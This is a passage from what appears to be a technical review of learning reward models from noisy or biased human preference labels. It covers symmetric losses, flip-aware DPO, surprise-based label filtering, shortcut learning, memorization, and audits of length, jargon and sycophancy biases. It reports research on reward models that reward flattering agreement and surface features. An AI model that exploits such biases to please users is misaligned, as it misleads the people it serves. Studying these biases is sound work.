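A loss is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$, where $z$ is the margin by which the model favours the recorded winner. With a symmetric loss, the developer doesn't have to choose ε. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = 1/(1+e^z)$, is symmetric with $K = 1$. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses in Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO).

Their proof starts from the unbiased correction. Applying it to a symmetric loss gives

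$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{\ell(z) - \varepsilon K}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The corrected loss is the original loss, shifted and multiplied by a positive constant, so the correction doesn't change which reward model has the lowest loss. The developer can leave it out and doesn't need to know the flip rate ε. When the flip rate is constant, the average loss on noisy labels is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the average loss on clean labels, plus a constant. This holds for any set of candidate reward models, however restricted.

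If the flip rate varies with difficulty, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ varies from pair to pair, so errors change how much each pair counts. Menon and colleagues showed that a flexible enough model still picks the right winners if every rate is below one half. In this respect, symmetric losses are safer than the unbiased loss with the wrong rate, which could require the model to predict a probability of 105%.

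Nishimori and colleagues got encouraging results with symmetric losses, but tested only constant flip rates. They had models compare pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher reward, and flipped labels at random. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 58% for the ordinary log-loss, compared with 69% for the sigmoid loss and 71% for the ramp loss, both of which are symmetric.

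Another test trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the UltraFeedback dataset and used GPT-4o-mini to compare its answers with reference answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model's win rate was 55.5% for DPO and 55.2% for rDPO with the true flip rate, so knowing the exact rate did not help rDPO in this test. The sigmoid loss reached 60.7%, but it was also ahead of DPO without added flips, by 63.3% to 60.3%, so some of its advantage probably had nothing to do with the added noise.

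On the test pair, let $z$ be the score of the longer response minus the score of the shorter one. The average symmetric loss on the recorded labels is

$$0.56\,\ell(z) + 0.44\,\ell(-z) = 0.44K + 0.12\,\ell(z),$$

which is smallest when the longer response is far ahead. With careful judgements, the average would be $0.6K - 0.2\,\ell(z)$, which is smallest when the shorter response is far ahead. The symmetric loss therefore keeps the wrong order.

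The sigmoid loss also discards how close the result was. On this pair alone, the ordinary log-loss reaches its minimum at a lead of 0.24 points, while the sigmoid loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses preserve the ranking of responses but not the size of the rewards. When the labels rank the wrong response first, the sigmoid loss can give that response a larger lead than the log-loss would.

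### An average rate that does not hold for each pair

In Nishimori and colleagues' model, the flip rate depends only on whether the first or second response in the pair is better, and not on what either response contains. They say that their theory also covers "asymmetric" errors, such as those of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's, but a model with this flip rate does not show that symmetric losses protect against that kind of directional error.

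Call the flip rate $\varepsilon_p$ when the first response is better and $\varepsilon_n$ when the second is. If the first response is better in a share $\pi_p$ of comparisons, their lemma treats these errors as equivalent to a constant rate of

$$\pi_p\,\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi_p)\,\varepsilon_n.$$

The proof uses the fact that swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. Nishimori and colleagues imagine doing this to a random half of the pairs. The first response is then better half the time, and the average flip rate is the same whichever response is better.

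This is correct for averages over the dataset, but the next step of the proof uses the average as the flip rate for every comparison, which doesn't follow. Suppose every comparison in a dataset is like the test pair, with the longer response first. Then $\pi_p = 0.4$, $\varepsilon_p = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon_n = 0.30$. Both flip rates are below one half, as the theory requires, and the lemma gives a constant rate of 20%. At that rate the longer response would win 44% of the labels, but it actually wins 56%. Randomly swapping the order of the responses doesn't change this, because each label stays with the response it favours.

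The equivalence holds for the first section's annotator who favours whichever response appears first, because randomizing the order averages the two flip rates within each pair. It fails for the annotator who always prefers GPT-4. If GPT-4's response always comes first, the flip rates are 0 and 100%, and the second is above the theory's limit of one half. Every label then favours GPT-4, and so does a reward trained on them. If the platform shuffles the responses, the errors still depend on which model wrote each response, so two rates based on position can't describe them. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that their analysis assumes error rates don't depend on the individual comparison.

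### A separate flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption of a constant rate. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates a flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each comparison. If the model gives the recorded winner probability $p$, the loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big].$$

This is the exact log-loss that smoothing approximates, except that the flip rate can vary between pairs. If the estimated flip rates are right, it corrects both the wrong-date pair and the hidden-bug pair. With flip rates of 5% and 30%, it converts the observed 86% and 66% back to 90% for both.

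A logistic model predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards, each summarized as an average and an absolute difference. Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the responses are swapped, because their order in the dataset can be arbitrary. The features therefore show how much the lengths differ, but not which response is longer.

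The estimated flip rate is therefore the same whether the longer or the shorter response is truly better. FA-DPO can represent annotators who make more mistakes when lengths differ a lot, but not annotators whose mistakes favour the longer response. To explain the test pair with a single flip rate $f$, it would need

$$0.4\,(1-f) + 0.6\,f = 0.56, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = 0.8.$$

The logistic model can produce a flip rate of 0.8 even though only 20% of the labels are wrong, but the same rate would then apply to other pairs with the same features. Suppose annotators make the same kind of errors on another pair, where careful readers favour the longer response 60% of the time. The longer response then gets 69% of the labels, from which a flip rate of 0.8 would infer a true preference of only 18%. No single flip rate can explain the 69%, because flipping labels at the same rate in both directions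 cannot raise the longer response's share above 60%. A single rate also fails when the responses are equally good, because it would always give 50%, while the longer response gets 62.5% of the labels.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the flip rates are accurate, minimizing their loss on noisy labels gives the same result as minimizing the ordinary loss on clean ones. They also prove that training finds the right flip model quickly if the preference model is already accurate. Neither theorem applies when both the flip rates and the preference model are inaccurate.

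The proof of the second theorem in the extended version of *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also excludes pairs that are close to a tie. Changing the estimated flip rate barely changes the predicted labels for these pairs, so their labels are of little use in estimating that rate. But a weak preference for length has the most influence in close comparisons.

FA-DPO first trains the policy with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels, then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy. On the test pair, ordinary training would learn that the longer response wins 56% of the time. That preference and a flip rate of zero already fit the labels perfectly. As the previous section showed, the labels alone aren't enough to identify a different explanation as the correct one.

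To test the method, Xu and colleagues used a randomly initialized logistic model, based on the same kinds of features, to decide which labels to flip. It flipped every label whose predicted flip probability was above 0.8. They then measured how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked responses correctly on unflipped UltraFeedback test data:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
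|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The unbiased loss of rDPO helped at lower flip rates, but with 40% of labels flipped it was worse than DPO and slightly worse than guessing. This is plausible when flips are concentrated in particular groups of pairs, because with ε = 0.4 the correction multiplies every observed margin by five, including those that errors have reversed. FA-DPO was much more accurate. It had a similar advantage on a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where its accuracy at 40% flips was 78.9%, against 65.0% for DPO.

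These are good results for errors concentrated on certain kinds of comparison. The flip model used only the length features, while the simulated errors could also depend on the others, so the model lacked some of the information used to generate the errors. But none of the features recorded which response was longer, so the simulated errors could not depend on that, and the experiment doesn't test whether FA-DPO can correct a preference for length.

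### Discounting labels that look surprising

Some methods use the model's own predictions to decide which labels to trust. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, propose Hölder-DPO, which gives a label less influence when the model assigns it a low probability. They prove that a flipped label's influence approaches zero as that probability approaches zero, and that DPO, cDPO and rDPO lack this property.

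Hölder-DPO estimates the share of wrong labels by assuming that a model with the right preferences would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is reasonable for a label that ranks a refusal above a correct answer. But on the test pair, even a perfect model would give a 40% probability to a label favoring the longer response, so a flipped label there would not stand out as improbable.

Once a model has learned the annotators' bias, surprise can also be a misleading sign of a flipped label. Of the 56% of labels that favour the longer response, 18 percentage points are flips, so 32% of these labels are wrong. Of the 44% that favour the shorter response, only 2 points are flips, or 4.5%. But the biased model assigns lower probability to labels that favour the shorter response, so a filter that removes the most surprising labels first would start with the more accurate group.

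RIME, a method for training simulated robots, relies on surprise in this way. It keeps labels that are close to the reward model's predictions and reverses some of those that are far from them. Li and colleagues tested it with errors at rates of 10% to 40%, either spread evenly across comparisons or concentrated on comparisons with particular features. They also tested three methods without explicit denoising, called PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF. The table gives the average return over five runs on the running-robot task, with 40% of labels wrong:

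| Where the errors fall | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all pairs | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Pairs with close predicted rewards | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Similar movements with close predicted rewards | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| Pairs chosen by differences in joint torque | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |

RIME had the highest return when errors were spread evenly, but it almost completely failed when the errors fell on pairs with close predicted rewards. The other methods still learned something from the same kind of labels. Across three movement tasks, RIME did worse with feature-related errors than with evenly spread ones in 65 of 96 comparisons.

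In other cases, RIME performed better when errors were related to features than when they were spread evenly. On the walking task, with 30% of labels wrong, its return was 625 with errors related to joint torque and 363 with evenly spread errors. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, with 40% wrong, the returns were 2,907 with errors related to the arm's movement and 1,238 with evenly spread errors. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognize a consistent group of wrong labels. A pattern in the errors can therefore help a filter find them if the reward model hasn't already learned that pattern.

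The comparison with the other three methods is less damaging to RIME than the paper suggests. According to the text, RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on the running task, 63% on the two-legged walking task and 56% on the four-legged one. But in the paper's tables, at least one of the other methods had a higher average return in only 24 (86%), 13 (46%) and 8 (29%) of each task's 28 settings with feature-related errors. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the others would outperform RIME 75% of the time. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs.

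Li and colleagues define their flip rates as the same whichever movement comes first, so their experiments test where errors fall and don't directly test a preference like the one for length. They also gave the training method information it would not normally have, namely that errors were more likely on similar movements and what share of the labels was wrong. The method then left out that share of the most similar pairs. On the two-legged walking task, this consistently did better than RIME alone.

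## Why reward models learn surface features more readily than substance

Directional error biases even a perfectly fitted reward, as the length bonus example showed. But real reward models are neural networks trained for a limited time on limited data, and such networks tend to learn easily detected features first. A reward model can therefore give length more weight than the labels justify, sometimes even when every label is correct.

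### Shortcuts and simple features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't what the labels should measure. A standard example is a classifier that has to tell water birds from land birds. Most photographs of water birds also show water, so a classifier that detects water does well in training but fails on a duck in a field. Robert Geirhos and colleagues described this kind of failure in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Harshay Shah and colleagues described a likely cause in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their data with simple functions, even when a more complex function would be more reliable.

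*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. Shape determined the answer, but the researchers also coloured the digits so that colour predicted it less reliably. They trained new networks on datasets of different sizes, then tested them on images where only one of the features matched the label. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape, which is harder to learn but predicts the label better.

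A network can detect length in almost any preference pair, but to tell whether a database command will run, for example, it has to know the database's rules about transactions.

Which features are simple for a network to learn also depends on its design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard activation functions, which transform the signals inside a network, with functions fitted to each task. When an image task could be solved with a shortcut, networks with different activation functions learned different features. The standard functions were close to ideal for ordinary image classification but worse for several other kinds of task, including predictions from tables of data. These experiments did not use preference data, so they don't show how strong the simplicity bias is in a reward model.

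### How an easy feature slows the learning of a hard one

Suppose one response in every pair is better, always by the same amount. The better response is longer in 90% of pairs and shorter in the rest, again by a fixed amount. Annotators ignore length and choose the better response 90% of the time. The reward model starts by giving all responses equal scores. On each pair, the average push towards the better response is the share of labels favouring it minus the model's predicted probability that annotators choose it. At the start, this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

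The weight on quality receives the full push of 0.4. The weight on length receives only 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32, because the better response is longer in 90% of the pairs and shorter in 10%. The weight on length can still grow much faster, because the network can detect length from the start but has to learn to recognize quality. If it could detect both equally well, it would learn quality faster.

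While the model scores only length, that weight stops growing when the model gives the longer response a probability of 82%. This is the longer response's actual share of the labels (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The push towards quality has then fallen to

$$0.9\,(0.9-0.82) + 0.1\,(0.9-0.18) = 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.144,$$

about a third of what it was at the start. Half of it comes from the few pairs in which the shorter response is better.

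The log-loss causes this slowdown. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that in DPO, pairs the model already predicts confidently contribute little to further training. This holds whether the confidence came from quality or from length.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified network. Early in training, the network learns the misleading feature faster than the relevant one if the misleading feature is still stronger after its strength is discounted for how often it points the wrong way. In the example above, this discount reduces the push from 0.4 to 0.32.

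With enough training, the weight on length in the example would return to zero and the better response would lead by 2.2 points, because only quality explains the labels exactly. Real networks may not drop a shortcut so completely. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found in controlled tasks that simpler or more predictive shortcuts slowed the learning of the relevant features. The networks kept the shortcut even after they had fully learned those features, and they used separate groups of connections for the two.

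### When more data moves a network off a shortcut

Marty and colleagues explain the switch from colour to shape by treating learning as data compression. A dataset of labels takes fewer bits to store if a model can predict them, but the model itself also takes up space. Let $L(p)$ be the number of bits needed to describe a model $p$, and $D(p)$ the average number of bits per label that it wastes because its predictions differ from the true probabilities. With $N$ labels, the best model by this standard minimizes

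$$L(p) + N\,D(p).$$

Suppose a model that uses only length takes 100 bits to describe, and a model that judges quality takes 1,100. The length model also needs 0.2 more bits to encode each label. The total description, model plus labels, is shorter with the length model up to 5,000 labels and with the quality model beyond that. If length were a better guide and the length model needed only 0.02 more bits per label, the switch would come at 50,000 labels. If the dataset had more pairs in which the shorter response is better, the switch would come at fewer labels.

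However, more data doesn't always help. In another version of the digit experiment, Marty and colleagues added small watermarks that predicted the label well in training but would not do so elsewhere. Using the watermarks required learning many separate patterns, so networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape instead. Networks trained on more data switched to the unreliable watermarks.

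Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed gradually, probably because they can use two features at once. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks have many partly useful features that are hard to separate.

The theory suggests that the effect of more data on a reward model depends on why length predicts the labels. If annotators judge quality accurately and length is only a rough guide to it, more data should eventually favour a model of quality. But if annotators themselves add a bonus for length, the best predictor of their labels includes that bonus. In the earlier simulated data, with a bonus of 0.3 points per unit, a model that ignores length uses about 0.013 more bits per label than one that includes it. If including length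 takes another 100 bits, the biased model needs fewer bits in total after fewer than 8,000 comparisons, and its advantage grows with each further comparison.

Most reward models also start from a pretrained language model, whereas Marty and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. They suggest pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the network already contains much of the necessary structure. A reward model may therefore need fewer comparisons to learn about factual accuracy than these experiments imply, but the researchers did not test this.

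### Mean differences and correlation with quality

Moya and colleagues ask which properties of the data lead a reward model to put weight on a surface feature once chance variation has averaged out. They divide the features of a response into core features, which determine how good it is, and spurious features, which don't. For each comparison, they subtract the losing response's features from the winning one's.

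Take one core feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average differences in quality and length between winners and losers. Let $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ be the averages of the squared differences, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ the average product of the two differences. While the score gaps are small, the fitted weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ satisfy

$$\Sigma_{cc}\,w_c + \Sigma_{cs}\,w_s = 2\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma_{cs}\,w_c + \Sigma_{ss}\,w_s = 2\mu_s.$$

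A reward model can learn to put weight on length when winners are longer than losers on average. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, so $\Sigma_{cs}$ is zero, and the average squared difference in length is 1. If winners are 0.15 units longer than losers on average, the weight on length is 0.3. Annotators would produce this difference if they gave responses a bonus of 0.3 points per unit of length.

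Correlation between length and quality also matters because it links their weights in the equations, so some of the weight that belongs to quality can end up on length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calls this leakage, and notes that the mean difference and the correlation are both properties of the distribution that the comparisons come from. More comparisons from the same distribution therefore don't remove the reliance on length that the mean difference and the correlation cause.

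### Reliance on length without annotator error

Leakage doesn't require annotator mistakes. A post about the same research, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, says that a model will give weight to how good a response looks even if the labels perfectly match how good it is. But the underlying theorem states only that this weight is "generically" nonzero, so the mean difference and the leakage can cancel, in which case the weight is zero.

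They do cancel if annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with quality alone. Suppose the differences in quality and length each have an average square of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Measure the weights as fractions of the true weight on quality, so that the right answer is 1 for quality and 0 for length. Better responses then tend to be longer, so correct labels also make winners longer on average. The equations become

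$$w_c + 0.8\,w_s = 1, \qquad 0.8\,w_c + w_s = 0.8,$$

and their solution is the right answer. For length to gain weight without annotator error, something else has to prevent the model from fitting quality exactly.

One possible cause is regularization, a penalty on large weights that developers add to reduce overfitting. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression with labels that depend only on the core features. Without a penalty, the expected reliance on the spurious features is zero. With one, the fitted model relies on them. In the example, suppose the penalty adds 0.2 to the coefficient of $w_c$ in the first equation and of $w_s$ in the second:

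$$1.2\,w_c + 0.8\,w_s = 1, \qquad 0.8\,w_c + 1.2\,w_s = 0.8.$$

The weight on quality falls to 0.7 and the weight on length rises to 0.2 because the penalty is smaller when the weight is divided between two correlated features than when it is all on one. This happens even with unlimited data if the penalty keeps the same strength relative to the average loss.

Testing on held-out data doesn't stop a reward model from relying on surface features such as length. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, in a linear model, the regularization penalty with the lowest held-out loss leaves the model relying on spurious features, and that a slightly stronger penalty would increase that reliance. A developer who chooses the penalty by held-out loss will therefore accept some reliance on length. They also prove that a simple kind of large network behaves like a regularized linear model, with a penalty that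 depends on the network's size.

A reward model may also be unable to measure quality accurately. Suppose it has only a noisy estimate of the difference in quality, with an independent error whose variance is 0.36. The average square of the estimate is then 1.36, and the equations become

$$1.36\,w_c + 0.8\,w_s = 1, \qquad 0.8\,w_c + w_s = 0.8.$$

The best weights are 0.5 on the estimate and 0.4 on length. Length now helps because it contains information about quality that the estimate lacks. An annotator who can't check an answer relies on its length for the same reason, but here the annotators judged correctly and only the model couldn't. More comparisons help only if they teach the model to estimate quality better.

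Moya and colleagues tested whether a model learns to rely on irrelevant features even when every training label is correct. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Others, such as building age and lobby size, did not, but had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value in the training data. The model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. A correlation of 0.99 is extreme, however, and leaves hardly any training pairs in which the irrelevant features favor the worse hotel.

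They also trained a neural network on simulated comparisons. When they reversed the correlation in the test data, its accuracy stayed at about 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Adding pairs of equally good options improved the results in both experiments.

### Which labels reward models learn by memorizing

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for shortcuts in reward models trained on real human preferences. They used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from COMMUNITY, the English part of another dataset of conversations with language models. PRISM users rated responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. COMMUNITY users chose the best of four responses, all from the same model.

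For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. They could then compare how well the models predicted the label on a pair after training on it with how well they predicted it otherwise. Counterfactual memorization is the difference between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

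If models trained on a pair give the chosen response a 90% probability and models trained without the pair give it 85%, the difference is 0.05, and the models could have predicted the label from other pairs. If the models trained without the pair give it only 20%, the difference is 0.70, and the models trained on it had to memorize the label. The researchers held out all of a user's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn that user's tastes from their other choices.

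Most pairs had high scores in both conditions, and strong memorization was rare. To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, the researchers described each response by 84 features, such as length, emotional tone and politeness, and added information from the datasets about users and models. They trained a small network to predict the memorization scores from these features and estimated how much each feature contributed to its predictions.

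The results for length fit the shortcut account. Features measuring a response's length and complexity contributed more for held-out pairs than for training pairs, averaging 0.36 versus 0.15 in PRISM and 0.20 versus 0.10 in COMMUNITY. Models tended to predict the user's choice without having seen the pair when the user had chosen the longer or more complex response, but more often had to memorize the label when the user had chosen the shorter or simpler one. In a separate analysis of PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs typically had a brief chosen response, sometimes a single word.

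Models also readily predicted that users would prefer a response that did what they asked, but had to memorize cases where users preferred a refusal. They did not show the suspected bias toward sycophancy, a tendency to support the user's view. The three features that measured it contributed little overall. When only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, models did worse on held-out pairs, whereas a shortcut for agreement would have made them do better.

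### How memorized exceptions can hide a shortcut

Suppose users choose the longer response in 70% of pairs, and a reward model learns to favour length and memorizes every exception. It then gets all of its training pairs right, which makes it look as if it has learned something better than a rule about length. On new pairs with the same split, it gets 70% right but misses every pair in which users chose the shorter response.

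A developer might not be concerned by that 70%, since Verhoeven and colleagues' actual models reached about 63% on held-out pairs from PRISM and 69% on those from COMMUNITY. To find the shortcut, the developer would have to measure accuracy separately on held-out pairs where the preferred response is shorter.

Memorization can also remove the pressure to learn a better rule. In the earlier example, the model stalled when it gave the longer response a probability of 82%. At that point, a pair whose label favors the shorter response pushes the model with a strength of 0.82. If the model memorizes that pair and gives the chosen response a probability of 95%, the push falls to 0.05. Such pairs had supplied half of the push towards quality, but they contribute very little once memorized.

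The memorized exceptions don't help reward models score the new responses a policy produces during training. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, the models then rely on the superficial differences they learned to favour.

### Easy pairs and the identity of the model

Memorization in PRISM depended most on which language model had written each response. The reward models favoured some language models' responses over others, in nearly the same order as users did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. When users preferred a response from a generally less popular model, the reward models did much worse on that pair if they hadn't trained on it.

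The reward models' preference for answers from popular models is partly reasonable, because those models may well write better answers. But the reward models were not given the models' names, so they must have picked up traces of each model in the text, such as characteristic phrasing. A new policy could have the same style without the same accuracy.

In COMMUNITY, where one model wrote all the responses, reward models instead had to memorize many choices by users with no more than secondary education. This was an artefact of recruitment, since these users didn't differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second round.

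Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the models memorized pairs that should have been easy. The models predicted the label better when users preferred the chosen response more strongly, but this preference margin mattered much less for held-out pairs than for pairs the models had trained on. The margin's average contribution was 0.35 for training pairs and 0.11 for held-out pairs in PRISM, and 0.83 and 0.38 in COMMUNITY. The researchers argue that a good reward model would predict the obvious cases from general rules and memorize only the close ones.

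This finding is harder to interpret than the one about length. For PRISM, the training loss included the gap between a user's ratings, which may have affected how well the models fitted pairs with large gaps. The loss for COMMUNITY did not include margins, but its margins were estimates based on how different users judged the same responses. If those users disagree, no reward model can fit all of their labels, so pairs with small margins will have lower training scores even if the model doesn't specifically memorize the easy pairs.

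The estimates for held-out pairs are noisy because each pair was absent from only five subsets, and the feature analysis shows associations, not causes. The researchers trained for three passes through the data to bring out memorization. Held-out accuracy was higher after a single pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY, so a developer would probably have stopped earlier and seen less memorization. On the other hand, they trained only about 2% as many parameters as the full model has, and earlier research suggests that training all of a model's parameters leads to more memorization.

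The models were also small. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, training on each pair in eight runs and holding it out in two. The scores for individual pairs correlated strongly with those from the smaller model, and almost the same groups of features were important. The larger model memorized slightly more but did hardly any better on held-out pairs. The researchers say this doesn't establish what happens in models with more than 10 billion parameters, which may recognize quality better and so rely less on length as a substitute.

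## Tracing biases in trained reward models back to the labels

When a reward model scores long answers too highly, the preference could come from its annotators, from the language model it started as, or from the way developers picked the responses to compare. To attribute it to the annotators convincingly, researchers need to show that the annotators' labels favour long answers, that people who judge carefully do not, and that changing only the labels changes the reward model.

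A correlation between a feature and a label in the training data is the easiest evidence to find, but it doesn't by itself show that a model learned to use the feature. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that read two sentences and decide how they are related. In the training data, the word "never" nearly tripled the odds of the label "contradiction". To test whether a trained classifier used such cues, they edited each cue out of a sentence without changing the meaning and checked whether the prediction changed. BERT, a small language model, relied on nine of the ten cues they tested, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on six.

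### What predicts human choices

The early evidence on agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big),$$

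where $\phi_i$ is +1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Because truthfulness is one of the features, the weight on agreement describes what happens between responses that GPT-4 considered equally truthful.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of the annotators' choices, though not always the strongest. Annotators were also more likely to choose truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model.

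This is fair evidence that the labels reward agreement with users, but the control for truthfulness depends on how accurately GPT-4 judged it. Users are often right, so responses that agree with them are more likely to be accurate. If GPT-4 missed some errors, part of the weight on agreement reflects truthfulness, just as length gained weight in the earlier example because the measure of quality was noisy.

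Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which had been trained partly on these labels. They used 266 misconceptions, each with a response that agreed with the user and responses that corrected the user. The model scored the agreeing response above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing response 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. We would expect the model and the crowdworkers to fail on similar cases if the model had learned from people. However, the researchers had used another preference model to pick the best of 4,096 candidates for each agreeing response, so these falsehoods were unusually persuasive.

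In a later audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether human labels that favor agreement with the user are mistaken. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of test items. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

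| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions and strongly favour agreement even with invalid moral claims. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. The support is weak because the three datasets differ in many other ways and HH-RLHF has the largest gap overall.

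Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a reward model on any of these labels. They point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to link agreement with reward in general, which an audit of the labels can't rule out.

### Exaggerating one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models, human judges and training labels on the same five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The paper calls a response vague if it touches on many aspects of a topic without being specific about any of them.

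To isolate a feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature, for example by making the answer longer and changing nothing else. But GPT-4o may make other changes whenever it rewrites a text, and these would also affect a comparison with the original answer. So they had it rewrite the exaggerated version to reduce the feature, and compared the two rewrites. They did this for 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy all expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and those for vagueness were research questions about language processing.

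Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most judges were crowdworkers, who had to justify their choices in writing, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions required specialist knowledge. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the same pairs. All four were trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human judges on more than half of those pairs. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it at a similar rate, and they disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. For sycophancy, the models chose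 the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

The reward models chose the version with jargon slightly less than half the time, so they favored jargon only relative to people, who chose it even less often. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, these two rates would have produced disagreement on about 49% of pairs. The actual figure was over 50%, so on these pairs the models' choices did not help predict which version people preferred.

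Some of the disagreement must come from the human judges. The reported agreement rates imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, which is roughly what random voting would produce. They were unanimous on 57% of the vagueness pairs, so that comparison is more reliable, although its judges knew the hypothesis.

The rewrites don't always isolate one feature either. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague version is also a list of labelled points, so a reward model that scores lists higher would favor it for that reason. The printed GPT-4o instruction for removing structure is actually to remove agreeable language. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, the structure pairs didn't test what they were meant to.

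### What the Skywork labels can explain

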